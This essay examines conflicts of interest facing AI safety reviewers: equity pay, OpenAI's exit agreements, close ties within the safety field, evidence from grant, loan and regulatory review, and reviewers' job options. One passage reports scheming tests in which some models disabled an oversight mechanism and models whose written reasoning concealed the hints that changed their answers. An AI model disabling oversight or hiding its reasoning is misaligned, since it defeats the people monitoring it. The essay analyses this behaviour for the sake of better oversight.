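In 2024, Adam Scholl proposed paying the people who assess AI risks in cash instead of equity. He argued that almost everyone whose job at an AI company was to raise the alarm stood to lose a lot of money by doing so. He thought it strange to debate elaborate ways of controlling AI while leaving such a basic conflict of interest in place.

Replacing safety reviewers' equity with cash would not be prohibitively expensive. One critic calculated that doing so for 1,000 employees would cost about $600 million a year, but only a small fraction of staff assess risks. Replacing the equity of 50 reviewers would cost about $28 million a year, assuming about $570,000 each, which is two-thirds of the pay in the critic's estimate. By comparison, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public offering.

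Deciding who counts as a reviewer would be harder, because safety roles overlap and senior managers have more influence on a launch than most safety staff. If the company paid only reviewers in cash, people might also be reluctant to move into or out of reviewing. Scholl's critics agreed that companies should define who is responsible for these decisions anyway.

Moving reviewers to a cash salary wouldn't affect the shares they already own, which could be worth $40 million for one person. The company could require reviewers to sell their shares and put the proceeds in a broad investment fund, but it would have to give them time. It would also have to compensate reviewers for unvested shares, or they would lose a lot of money by taking the job.

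Carlsmith considered Scholl's argument in 2025, after announcing that he was joining Anthropic. He accepted that equity created a real conflict of interest, which could bias what safety staff believed or lead them to choose what was best for shareholders, knowing it was worse for the world. He thought refusing equity would help, though staff could still worry about losing their salaries. But he decided to accept it for the time being and to reconsider if his role or the situation changed.

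He was open about having both charitable and personal reasons. The money could fund good causes, but it could also give him security, help his family and pay for his own projects later. He also pointed out that he would have a conflict of interest even before any equity vested, because he would receive it only if he stayed long enough.

Carlsmith distinguished Scholl's proposal from a policy of paying safety staff less. If safety researchers had to give up equity without compensation, some strong candidates would probably choose to build more capable models instead. A company might end up with reviewers who had no financial conflict but were worse at finding problems. Replacing the equity with cash of equal value would avoid this problem, although equity that might grow tenfold is hard to price fairly.

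The Anthropic employee who doubted that pledges change much had pledged half of their equity to charity and could not remember thinking about its value when arguing for something that would cost the company money. They thought their social and professional surroundings distorted their judgement far more than equity did. For example, they thought living in Berkeley or San Francisco might affect a person's outlook at least ten times as much. They also mentioned wanting to keep a high-status job, being afraid of hurting people's feelings and enjoying knowing secrets.

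Another participant replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Moore and colleagues' experiments support this objection, since subjects with a conflict of interest seemed to believe their own slanted judgements. The employee agreed that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it.

The employee may still be right that social surroundings matter more than equity, but no study of AI companies has compared the two. They're also hard to separate, because colleagues own equity too. A 5% fall in Anthropic's value would cost its employees $11.6 billion in total, or about $2.2 million each on average. If Dana were paid only in cash, she would have no stake of her own, but if she recommended the delay, she would still have to work with people who had lost that money and had reason to want her to be wrong.

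### When a warning costs the person who gives it

Some people who support cash pay still see an advantage in letting reviewers own equity. Colleagues may take a reviewer's warning more seriously if following it would cost the reviewer money. A reviewer with the same kind of pay as everyone else can say that a delay hurts them too, and engineers may be less inclined to see safety staff as a rival group.

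One participant in the debate objected that a company should respond to the evidence of danger, following a plan it made in advance. If its response depends on how much the reviewer has sacrificed, they argued, its process is already broken. Another participant accepted this as an ideal but didn't expect companies to reach it, and still concluded that they should pay reviewers in cash.

If owning equity makes reviewers warn only when they are very sure, the company would get fewer false alarms but also fewer warnings about dangerous models. In an invented example, 10 of 100 models are dangerous. Reviewers without equity warn about nine of these and 18 of the 90 safe models, so a third of their 27 warnings are right. Reviewers with equity warn about six dangerous models and two safe ones, so three-quarters of their eight warnings are right.

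Managers would have good reason to trust the shareholders' warnings more. But the reviewers with equity would miss four dangerous models, compared with one for the others, so a company that releases every model its reviewers don't object to would be worse off with shareholders as reviewers. The credibility argument is therefore stronger when the main danger is that managers ignore warnings than when it is that reviewers give too few.

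The advantage may also disappear outside the company, because outsiders can't tell whether a warning will lower the share price or help sell the product, or whether the person giving it is making a sacrifice. Hubinger said in September that AI might well kill everyone, but a record share sale still went ahead two months later. The public may find it easier to trust a reviewer who clearly owns no equity.

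### OpenAI's exit agreements

Equity usually gives employees a reason to protect a company's value. For several years, OpenAI also used it to discourage departing employees from criticizing the company. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked them to sign an agreement never to disparage it or reveal the agreement. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose equity that had already vested.

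The agreement discouraged criticism much more strongly than ordinary share ownership does. Suppose a former reviewer with $4 million in equity makes a criticism that lowers the company's value by 0.1%. The reviewer would normally lose $4,000, but under the agreement they could lose all $4 million.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI governance researcher, left in 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. He told the New York Times that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, and that he had been prepared to lose it. His case shows that the threat of losing that much money does not silence everyone. But his case became public because he refused to sign, and people who signed could not explain why they were quiet.

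Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the provision that allowed it to do so and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed a promise not to criticise the company. It also released those who had signed from that promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

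Former employees also worried that OpenAI could stop them from selling their shares. The shares did not trade publicly, so people could sell them only when the company arranged a sale, and OpenAI could decide who took part. A company that controls when its critics may sell can put pressure on them without confiscating anything. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI would give current and former employees the same limits in future sales.

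The agreements are good evidence that OpenAI had a means of buying silence, but they can't show how much criticism it prevented. Because they applied to people who were leaving, they are weak evidence about whether equity softened anyone's judgement while they worked there. They also make OpenAI's public record before May 2024 harder to interpret, since an outsider might have taken the lack of complaints from former safety staff as a good sign when the agreements may have discouraged them from speaking.

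### Leaving two months before vesting

Coxon, whose resignation Hubinger was answering, worked on pretraining at Anthropic, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and was not a safety reviewer. He resigned after four months, warning that AI could kill everyone. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left with no equity because employees had to stay for six months before theirs started to vest.

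Coxon said he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. This answers the suspicion that his warning was marketing for Anthropic. He probably gave up a lot of money, since the public offering was only ten weeks away, but the size of his grant isn't public.

He still had a financial interest in the industry because he had kept equity from his previous job at OpenAI. If customers left Anthropic after his resignation, OpenAI might benefit. But his warning was about AI companies in general, and if it led governments to slow them all down, his OpenAI shares would probably lose value. That makes his warning more credible than an attack on Anthropic alone would have been. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead it to do so later.

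Other researchers had resigned from AI companies over safety, particularly from Google, but Mills notes that they did so after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. This timing doesn't show that they waited for the money, since most people who have worked somewhere for years have some vested equity, and many need time to decide that a company is going wrong.

If equity does make people wait to speak up, even a short delay could matter. Suppose a reviewer decides in July that a launch would be dangerous, but says nothing until a large block of shares vests in September. The reviewer may then resign in protest and speak freely, but the model may have gone on sale in August. The public record would show a brave resignation, but not that the warning came too late to affect the launch.

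## Does a shared technical background blunt criticism?

Reviewers paid in cash rather than equity may still be close to the people whose work they review. Dana, the reviewer whose testing software crashed, may have studied with the engineers who built the model, use the same tools and see some of them at weekends. She will understand their work much better than a stranger would, but she may also want it to be good, and she may overlook the same problems they do because she learned the same methods.

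Audit firms rotate partners to limit familiarity, but rotation would not remove a shared technical background, which a reviewer has from her first day and takes with her to the next team. Studies of scientists and loan officers suggest that people judge work better when they are close to it, and that this can make up for the favouritism closeness brings. The studies are less reassuring about faults that a whole field overlooks.

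### How close are safety researchers to the builders?

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. To show how people join, they imagine a computer science student who reads about AI risk in a student group, takes a job building large language models, and spends their spare time reading papers about how to make such models safer. That person both builds the models and belongs to the safety community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the same research to warn that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that its members may come to think alike.

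AI safety has grown quickly, with applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rising about 20-fold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. But the article describes a small social world, centred on London and the San Francisco Bay Area, in which almost every Bay Area safety researcher has close friends or partners in their own office or at a leading AI company. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these ties in good faith. Transformer also has ties to the field, since its main funder pays for a good deal of AI safety research.

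People also move between AI companies and the outside groups that study or evaluate AI. Jacob Hilton worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding them, before running a nonprofit that studies alignment. Outside evaluators also recruit from AI companies. In the other direction, the forum user casebash complained in *casebash's shortform* that three people had left one forecasting and evaluation group for a startup that casebash expected to speed up AI. The user wanted such groups to hire more carefully, but also thought they needed people with varied views to counter bias. Those aims conflict if careful hiring means choosing only people who already share the group's fears.

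A safety reviewer who once trained models may know where they tend to fail, but one who hopes to join the training team has a reason not to annoy the people on it. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people move between safety and capability teams inside the leading companies.

Safety researchers have weaker links with people who study AI in other ways. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped the chains of co-authors that connect AI safety with AI ethics, which focuses on harms from systems already in use. They found that 1% of authors accounted for 58% of the shortest chains between the two fields. Removing the 100 best-connected authors from the map broke the connections between the fields.

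For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Those with technical backgrounds tended to value research on human participants less than others did, and they worked with other disciplines less often. About 71% of the survey sample worked in universities, so the results are only a rough guide to staff at AI companies.

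AI safety researchers are a close community, but those whom Baig and colleagues tested often disagreed about research proposals, which suggests that they don't all think alike. They may still have shared assumptions that none of them thought to question, and a measure of disagreement couldn't reveal those.

### Seeing more and wanting more

Close technical ties can make a reviewer better informed but also biased. These effects are easy to confuse because either may lead the reviewer to approve a colleague's work.

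Suppose half of all projects are sound and half are flawed. A distant, impartial reviewer approves 60% of the sound projects and 40% of the flawed ones. A close reviewer who knows more and has no bias might approve 80% and 20%. If the close reviewer also favours friends, those figures might rise to 90% and 30%. The biased reviewer then approves more projects overall than the distant one (60% against 50%) but fewer of the flawed ones (30% against 40%). A researcher has to know which projects were sound to separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of bias.

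In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) did this for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of working scientists score grant applications. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But good scientists are cited more often, so a simple comparison would have confused closeness with quality.

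Li's 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, explains how Li got around this problem. Each committee has permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who have similar qualifications but less influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Any difference in their success should then come from the greater influence of the permanent members who had cited them.

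Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Scientists often apply with nearly finished research and publish it whether or not they win the grant. Li therefore matched almost 100,000 applications to papers the applicants published soon afterwards, and used citations to those papers to measure quality.

The reviewers were biased in favour of work close to their own. Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of a grant by 2.2%, according to a summary in Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*. That would raise a 20% chance to about 20.4%. But the reviewers were also better at recognising good work in their own area. In the draft, quality and success were over 50% more closely related when at least one permanent member worked in the applicant's area.

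Excluding the close reviewers would have lowered the average quality of funded research by about 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). Li concludes in the published abstract that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. The margin was small, and stronger bias could have reversed the result.

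Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that closeness to a proposal's subject made reviewers harsher. In their experiment, run within a grant competition at an American medical school, 142 researchers each scored 15 proposals, chosen at random from 150, without knowing who had written them. On a ten-point scale, the reviewers whose research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the most distant reviewers did. If the school had relied only on the closest experts, the average proposal would have moved 32 places in the ranking.

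Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more problems. They looked for signs that reviewers were marking down competitors, such as especially low scores for the proposals closest to their own work, and found none. They could not check whether the experts' harsher scores were more accurate, because nobody knew the true quality of the proposals.

The hidden names may explain much of the difference from Li's results. The NIH reviewers knew whose work they were judging and had an interest in seeing their own area funded. A safety reviewer like Dana also knows who built the model. A company could imitate the experiment by giving a second expert Dana's logs without naming the model or launch, although an experienced colleague might guess.

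Fisman, Paravisini and Vig (2016), in *Cultural Proximity and Loan Outcomes*, studied closeness based on shared religion or caste rather than technical training. They used records on nearly three million borrowers from a state-owned bank in India that regularly moved its branch heads between branches. They compared lending to a religious or caste group under branch heads who belonged to that group with lending under those who did not.

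Total new lending to the group rose by 6.5% under a branch head of the same group. The rate of late payment fell by 0.6 percentage points, compared with an average of 8.6%. Mere favouritism should have raised it, because the extra loans would have gone to worse borrowers. The rate stayed lower after the branch head left, so officers had not just been extending new loans to hide bad ones. Loan sizes also varied more within the group, as expected if officers could better tell strong borrowers from weak ones.

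The researchers write in VoxDev's *Does your cultural background affect your credit profile?* that the results surprised them, and they could not rule out every form of favouritism. Paravisini also worked on the study of Argentine loan officers who held back bad news. Those officers had become responsible for particular loans over time, whereas lending in India rose as soon as the new branch head arrived. A shared background may therefore be less dangerous than a shared history of decisions.

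Part of the Indian result won't carry over to AI companies. Some borrowers may have repaid because a lender from their own community could more easily hold them to the agreement, but a model won't behave better because its reviewer went to university with the people who built it. Loan officers also learn fairly soon whether a borrower pays. Safety reviewers lack that feedback, so they have less chance to learn how to use their familiarity with the builders to make better judgments.

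These studies mostly concern what reviewers conclude, but close ties could also keep reviewers from saying what they think. NIH committee members voted anonymously, so they could mark down a friend's application without the friend knowing, whereas Dana has to put her name on a report that her friends will read. A company's rules can also keep staff quiet. One former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed research papers closely and commented mostly on how they would look, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. If that is right, some criticism is missing from the public record because of management rather than friendship.

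### Faults that nobody looks for

Even a completely impartial reviewer can miss what the builders missed. Research on peer review suggests how this happens. Teplitskiy and colleagues examined the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience papers submitted to *PLOS ONE*, which asks reviewers to judge only whether a paper is scientifically valid. They measured how closely co-authorship connected each reviewer to the paper's authors. A reviewer might have written a paper with one of the authors, written one with an author's co-author, or been more distantly connected.

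Reviewers' scores rose by about 0.11 points, on a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept), for each step closer they were to the author in the co-authorship network. Favours to friends might explain higher scores from direct co-authors, but co-authors of co-authors also gave higher scores than more distant reviewers, though they had little to gain. Teplitskiy and colleagues think "schools of thought" explain this better, because connected scientists make similar assumptions and so find each other's methods convincing.

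They could not tell whether close reviewers were too lenient or distant ones too harsh. Either way, excluding an author's friends from the review would not remove the pattern. A company that stopped Dana from reviewing her old classmates' work might replace her with someone who had never met them but would accept the same test for the same reasons.

Li's study can't settle how serious this problem is, because it measured quality by citations. If a school of thought makes a mistake, its members may keep citing one another's papers, and a reviewer who shares the mistake will appear to have good judgement.

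Tests for "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, show how a test and its interpretation can depend on the same assumption. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to pursue a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, "at all costs". The model then found information suggesting that its developers wanted something else. It also had a chance to disable an oversight mechanism, which some models took. The researchers called this scheming and cited the models' written reasoning as evidence that they understood what they were doing.

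A sceptic might say the model was obeying a very emphatic instruction, and might also question whether its written reasoning can be trusted. In another experiment, researchers slipped hints about the right answer into test questions. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but the hint appeared in their reasoning only 20% to 30% of the time.

Suppose a hint changes a model's answer in 100 runs, and the model's written reasoning reveals this in 25. An engineer who monitors the model by reading its reasoning will miss the other 75, and so will a safety reviewer who relies on the same text, even if the two dislike each other. Safety researchers know about this weakness because people in their own field measured it, but assumptions that nobody has tested are more worrying.

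Shared assumptions can also make reviewers too severe. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Those researchers wrote down the most impressive examples, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, and rarely checked how often such examples would occur by chance. Similarly, people who took up AI safety because they fear rogue AI may be too quick to see signs of it.

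Their warning was about models from 2025 and earlier, and they did not dismiss the danger. Since the Hugging Face incident, reviewers no longer depend only on contrived tests.

The ape research also suggests that an insider can find a field's mistakes. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped his chimpanzee would act as an interpreter in the jungle, recorded every session with its trainers and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting the animal without realising it. Terrace was as close to the work as anyone, but he had collected evidence that could prove him wrong. When he published his results, the field lost its funding, which may help explain why others had been reluctant to look for such mistakes.

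Explainable AI, which tries to show people how a model reached its answer, is a less dramatic example. Bo and colleagues point out that the field assumed such explanations would help people work with AI. When researchers later tested this on people, they found that explanations could make users trust a model too much and make worse decisions. Engineers could have reviewed one another's methods for years without discovering this, because the problem was how people reacted to the explanations.

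Anthropic's survey of 16 technical staff about Claude Opus 4.6 may have had a similar gap. It studied people to settle a technical question, and a survey specialist would probably have objected to the leading wording and the one-sided follow-up. But METR, whose researchers have much the same technical background as Anthropic's, criticised both. Anthropic therefore can't have missed these problems solely because of its staff's training. METR's separate position, or just its task of looking for faults, may have mattered more.

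### When distance costs too much

Outsiders often can't follow the work, which gives safety teams a strong practical argument for hiring people close to it. To judge the six crashed runs, Dana has to read the logs and recognise that the model was close to succeeding. A philosopher or an accountant with no stake in the launch might see only error messages in the same logs, and would then have to rely on an engineer to interpret them.

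Evidence from grant review supports this argument, at least for detailed technical faults. In the medical school experiment, the experts closest to the work were the most critical, and NIH committees chose better research with close reviewers than they would have without them. Replacing knowledgeable reviewers with impartial strangers could make a company's safety reviews more lenient, because the strangers would notice fewer faults.

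An expert's greater skill is a weaker argument against adding an outsider than against replacing the expert with one. Suppose a test contains 100 possible faults and an expert finds 80. A second expert who uses exactly the same methods finds the same 80, so 20 remain. An outsider with different methods finds only half of all the faults, but that includes half of the 20 the expert missed, so 10 remain. If the company kept only the outsider, 50 would remain.

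| Reviewers | Faults missed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One expert | 20 |
| Two experts with the same methods | 20 |
| One expert and one outsider | 10 |
| One outsider alone | 50 |

The example overstates the outsider's value. Faults that an expert misses are probably harder to find than average, and if the outsider found only a tenth of them, the pair would still miss 18. The outsider would also raise some mistaken objections, which the expert would have to spend time answering. A second expert would also help a little, because two real experts don't overlook exactly the same things.

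Whether the outsider is worth the trouble depends on the question and the time available. With seven days until a launch, a newcomer can't learn how the testing software fails, and Dana's company would do better to ask another expert to read the logs. But an intelligent outsider can help decide whether a test measures the right danger or how to count a crashed run, since a company can make these decisions months before any launch.

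Outsiders may be especially useful when someone proposes an unfamiliar danger or a new kind of test. Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave the most novel proposals lower scores, perhaps because experts misjudge ideas that don't fit what they know. The researchers could not entirely rule out that these proposals were worse. If safety reviewers react the same way, they could be very good at finding faults in a standard test and still dismiss a colleague who says it is the wrong test.

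Experts may still heed an outsider's objection. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities saw other reviewers' scores and could then change their own. Whether the other reviewers came from a similar field made no measurable difference. Evaluators were more likely to lower their scores after seeing critical ones than to raise them after seeing favourable ones. A single critic might therefore make a safety panel more cautious, though these evaluators had no product waiting to be released and no colleagues who would be angry about a delay.

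A company can find reviewers who can read a log and aren't Dana's friends. Teplitskiy and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers from varied professional networks. For an intrusion test, that might mean a security specialist who has spent years breaking into computer networks and has never trained a language model. For a survey of staff, it might mean a statistician who would have asked Anthropic to check all 16 answers.

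## Can safety staff afford to leave or object?

A reviewer who can easily find comparable work risks less by objecting. A security specialist who objects to a launch and loses the job can go back to testing banks' networks. Someone whose skill is testing the newest AI models would find it harder to replace the job, because only a few companies build those models.

Suppose Dana earns $850,000 a year, roughly the mid-level pay one participant gave in the 2024 debate about equity, and thinks an objection has a 5% chance of costing her the job. If a rival would hire her at the same pay after three months, losing the job would cost her about $210,000, so the expected cost of objecting is about $11,000. If the best job she could find paid $500,000, and she would otherwise have stayed three more years, losing the job would cost her $1.05 million, and the expected cost of objecting would be about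 $53,000. Her financial reason to keep quiet is almost five times as large in the second case, even though her evidence about the model is the same.

Having no other job to go to is most likely to make a safety employee keep quiet about her concerns. It could also soften her judgement, since deciding that nothing is wrong may be more comfortable than having concerns she can't afford to raise.

An early Anthropic employee with tens of millions of dollars in vested shares can afford to lose their salary, but a recent recruit whose equity is mostly unvested can't. The early employee would still lose the work itself, which may matter more than the pay to someone who joined out of fear of AI.

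### How many other jobs are there?

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, published in March, Olson (2026) roughly estimated how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the total was about 373 out of more than 11,000 people, or 3.4%. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI. These figures give only a sense of scale, because the companies define safety work differently and have grown since.

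There are more safety jobs outside the companies, but few resemble Dana's. A 2025 online count found about 1,100 full-time AI safety staff, up from 400 in 2022, including some at the companies themselves. About 600 did technical work. Only three of the organisations specialised in testing models, and they had about 100 technical staff between them, half of whom worked for the British government's AI Security Institute. The count put the European Union's AI Office at 50 people and its US government equivalent at 10. Commenters thought the count missed many people, especially in universities and in China.

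Pay outside AI companies is lower, mainly because non-profits and governments can't offer equity. METR advertises salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. If a third of Dana's $850,000 total pay is cash, or about $283,000, a senior job at METR could raise her cash income but cut her total pay by about $350,000. Many other non-profits and government bodies probably pay much less than METR.

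METR's founder, Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI, says it can raise the money it needs but can't find enough good people. It has 35 staff and would like to be many times larger. That is encouraging for experienced reviewers who want to leave their companies, but less so for junior ones, because organisations short of senior staff have nobody to train newcomers and prefer people who need little supervision. Training programmes expect to produce between 2,000 and 2,500 new AI safety researchers in 2026, more than the whole field employed the year before, by a 2025 count.

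The wider job market looks better than the market for Dana's skills. AI safety vacancies rose by 91% in a year, according to LinkedIn figures reported in InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026). But the examples given include jobs enforcing content rules and protecting children online, which would not help someone who tests whether models can break into networks.

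Much less money goes to safety work than to building AI. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a rough online compilation, estimates that the world spends between $700 million and $1.25 billion a year on AI safety and more than $100 billion on making AI more capable. Some outside jobs may also depend on the companies' success, since Anthropic's staff and founders plan to give away much of their equity. A reviewer who leaves Anthropic could join a non-profit whose donors' wealth depends on Anthropic's share price.

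Leaving also means losing everyday access to unreleased models. Outside evaluators see them only when a company allows it, and university researchers may not see them at all. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that AI companies are also drawing away the professors and students who could help society govern what the companies build.

In such a small field, a future employer may well know someone who worked with Dana. If her old colleagues call her difficult, that could hurt her chances of being hired, particularly if she can't reveal the confidential results that would justify her objection. But objecting could also help her, because many people in AI safety admire those who speak up, and an evaluator like METR has good reason to want a reviewer who has challenged a product team. There seems to be no systematic evidence on which reaction is more common.

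### The people whom companies compete to hire

In 2026, some AI researchers seemed to have more power over their employers than their employers wanted. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report from October, describes a small group of elite researchers who challenged executives and shaped company policy. The best researchers are so scarce that companies have offered a few of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies also let them argue in public about the AI race, and an OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives must take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep such people.

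Rival AI companies compete for top researchers. In June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced within the same week that they were leaving for OpenAI and Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*).

OpenAI staff told Axios that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California on independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

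It is hard to know how much of this the researchers caused. OpenAI said its policy positions follow from what it sees in its own technology. Curi also notes that executives were responding to public anger about AI and to safety incidents, and that once they expected some regulation anyway, they had reason to help write it. The companies' tolerance also had limits, since OpenAI dismissed three employees the day before the article appeared, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information.

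People who make models more capable probably have most of this influence. If one of them leaves, the company may fall behind, and the rival that hires them may pull ahead. If Dana leaves, the company has to find someone else to read the logs, but its next model may not be delayed. If she joins a rival, she will mainly improve its safety reviews, which hardly hurts her old employer. Even Coxon, whose resignation drew the most attention in 2026, trained models and did not review them.

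Some safety staff share this advantage. Improving a model's behaviour often takes the same skills as improving its abilities, so other teams and companies would hire researchers who do either. That makes it easier for them to leave, though perhaps only for a job they think is harmful. Evaluators who specialise in biology, and advisers who mainly read other people's results, have fewer such options.

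Safety staff can also embarrass a company in a way other staff can't. If the person responsible for testing a model resigns and calls it dangerous, customers and regulators are likely to notice. But a reviewer can use the threat of a public resignation only once, and it works only if management believes it.

The successes Axios lists also concern politics, such as donations, bills and government contracts. None involves a reviewer who delayed a model. Executives may find it easier to give way on a bill that might pass anyway than on a launch date, so influence over the company's lobbying is weak evidence of influence over its safety decisions.

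### A petition that the bosses signed

The best-known collective action by AI staff in 2026 was the July letter about slowing AI development, published as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. The letter was milder than some headlines suggested, since it did not ask any company to pause.

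The letter had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later passed 1,300. Of the first 20 people listed on the website, 10 are chief executives, chief scientists, co-founders or similar leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Three have titles that refer to safety, risk or resilience. People with less prominent safety jobs also signed, including a member of OpenAI's team that prepares for misaligned models.

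For most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, signing the letter calling for a brake on AI can't have taken much courage. Both companies endorsed it from their official accounts, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). A junior reviewer at Anthropic who signed was agreeing with the chief executive. The letter is good evidence that many insiders worry about the pace of AI, but little evidence of whether they could safely oppose their own managers.

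Staff at Meta took a greater risk. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published his opposition to that kind of thinking on the same day, and the company's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed anyway. But rivals would hurry to hire a researcher like Zhao. A better test of leverage would be a letter from ordinary safety reviewers asking their own company to hold back a particular model.

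### Favours for a future employer, or a display of skill?

Being able to get another job makes it easier to object, but hoping for one can also affect how a reviewer behaves. Economists call the movement of people between an agency and the firms it oversees a "revolving door", and they have two rival predictions about its effect. A reviewer who hopes to work for a firm may go easy on it as a favour, or may be especially thorough and tough to show potential employers their ability.

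Evidence on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, supports the second prediction. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. Later, 31% of them joined private law firms. The researchers looked at whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally, which makes powerful enemies, as well as how much money it collected and whether criminal proceedings followed.

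SEC lawyers who later joined firms that often defend clients against the agency had been tougher than their colleagues while at the SEC. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a typical firm, the cases of those who joined a firm with more SEC work than three-quarters of the others had 28% higher damages. They were also 6.8% more likely to be followed by criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive. Abler lawyers might both win more and get better job offers, so the researchers adjusted for signs of ability, and the result remained.

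The study found some signs of favours. Enforcement was weaker on a few measures when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or later joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study also covered only cases in which the SEC had filed charges, so it could not detect favours done by not bringing a case. A safety reviewer could similarly skip a test that might produce an awkward result.

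Patent examiners behaved more as the first prediction suggests. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many leave for law firms that file applications and pay much more. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million applications to the examiners who handled them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical area, so examiners could not pick easy cases from firms they liked.

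Examiners who left the patent office granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more generous to other firms in the same postal area, where they might have hoped to work. They were most lenient in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who left also favoured firms near their old university, but those who stayed did not. It would be hard to explain all this by some firms writing better applications. Later patents also cited the patents they granted to their future employers 21% to 27% less often, which suggests those patents were worse.

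Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that the pattern in their data doesn't require any deal, since examiners who simply avoided annoying a possible employer would produce it too. They also can't tell whether examiners knowingly did favours or were lenient without realising it.

Credit analysts seem both to leave and to object. They judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and investment banks often hire them from rating agencies. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) studied 245 analysts at the agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings of securities backed by bundled loans. It measured each analyst's accuracy using the corrections a separate Moody's team made to ratings that turned out to be wrong.

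Prestigious banks preferred accurate analysts. Analysts whose accuracy was one standard deviation higher were 78% more likely to get a job at one, and analysts became more accurate when their chances of a bank job rose. But analysts who had been optimistic about a bank's deals were also more likely to end up there. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (2016) similarly found that another group of analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not those of other firms they rated. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe that effect as modest.

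These results are consistent with each other if the effect of a possible future job depends on whether that employer gains from the decision under review. A defence firm doesn't lose when the SEC wins a large penalty from someone else's client, and it may want to hire the lawyer who won it, whereas a firm that files patents gains directly from a generous examiner. *The good and bad of the revolving door depend on context* (2025) likewise argues that the effects vary by agency.

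A rival AI company gains nothing if Dana is lenient about her own company's model, and METR would probably prefer a reviewer known for being strict, so the hope of an outside job should encourage her to be careful. The hope of promotion within her company is more likely to bias her, because a manager who decides on her promotion may also gain from a mild report. Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter found in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* that Moody's was more likely to promote accurate analysts but less likely to promote those who often downgraded companies. Analysts who were accurate without being too negative were about twice as likely to be promoted.

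Outside reviewers can have this problem too. An evaluator who would like to join the company whose model they are testing is in much the same position as the patent examiner, and some evaluators do make that move.

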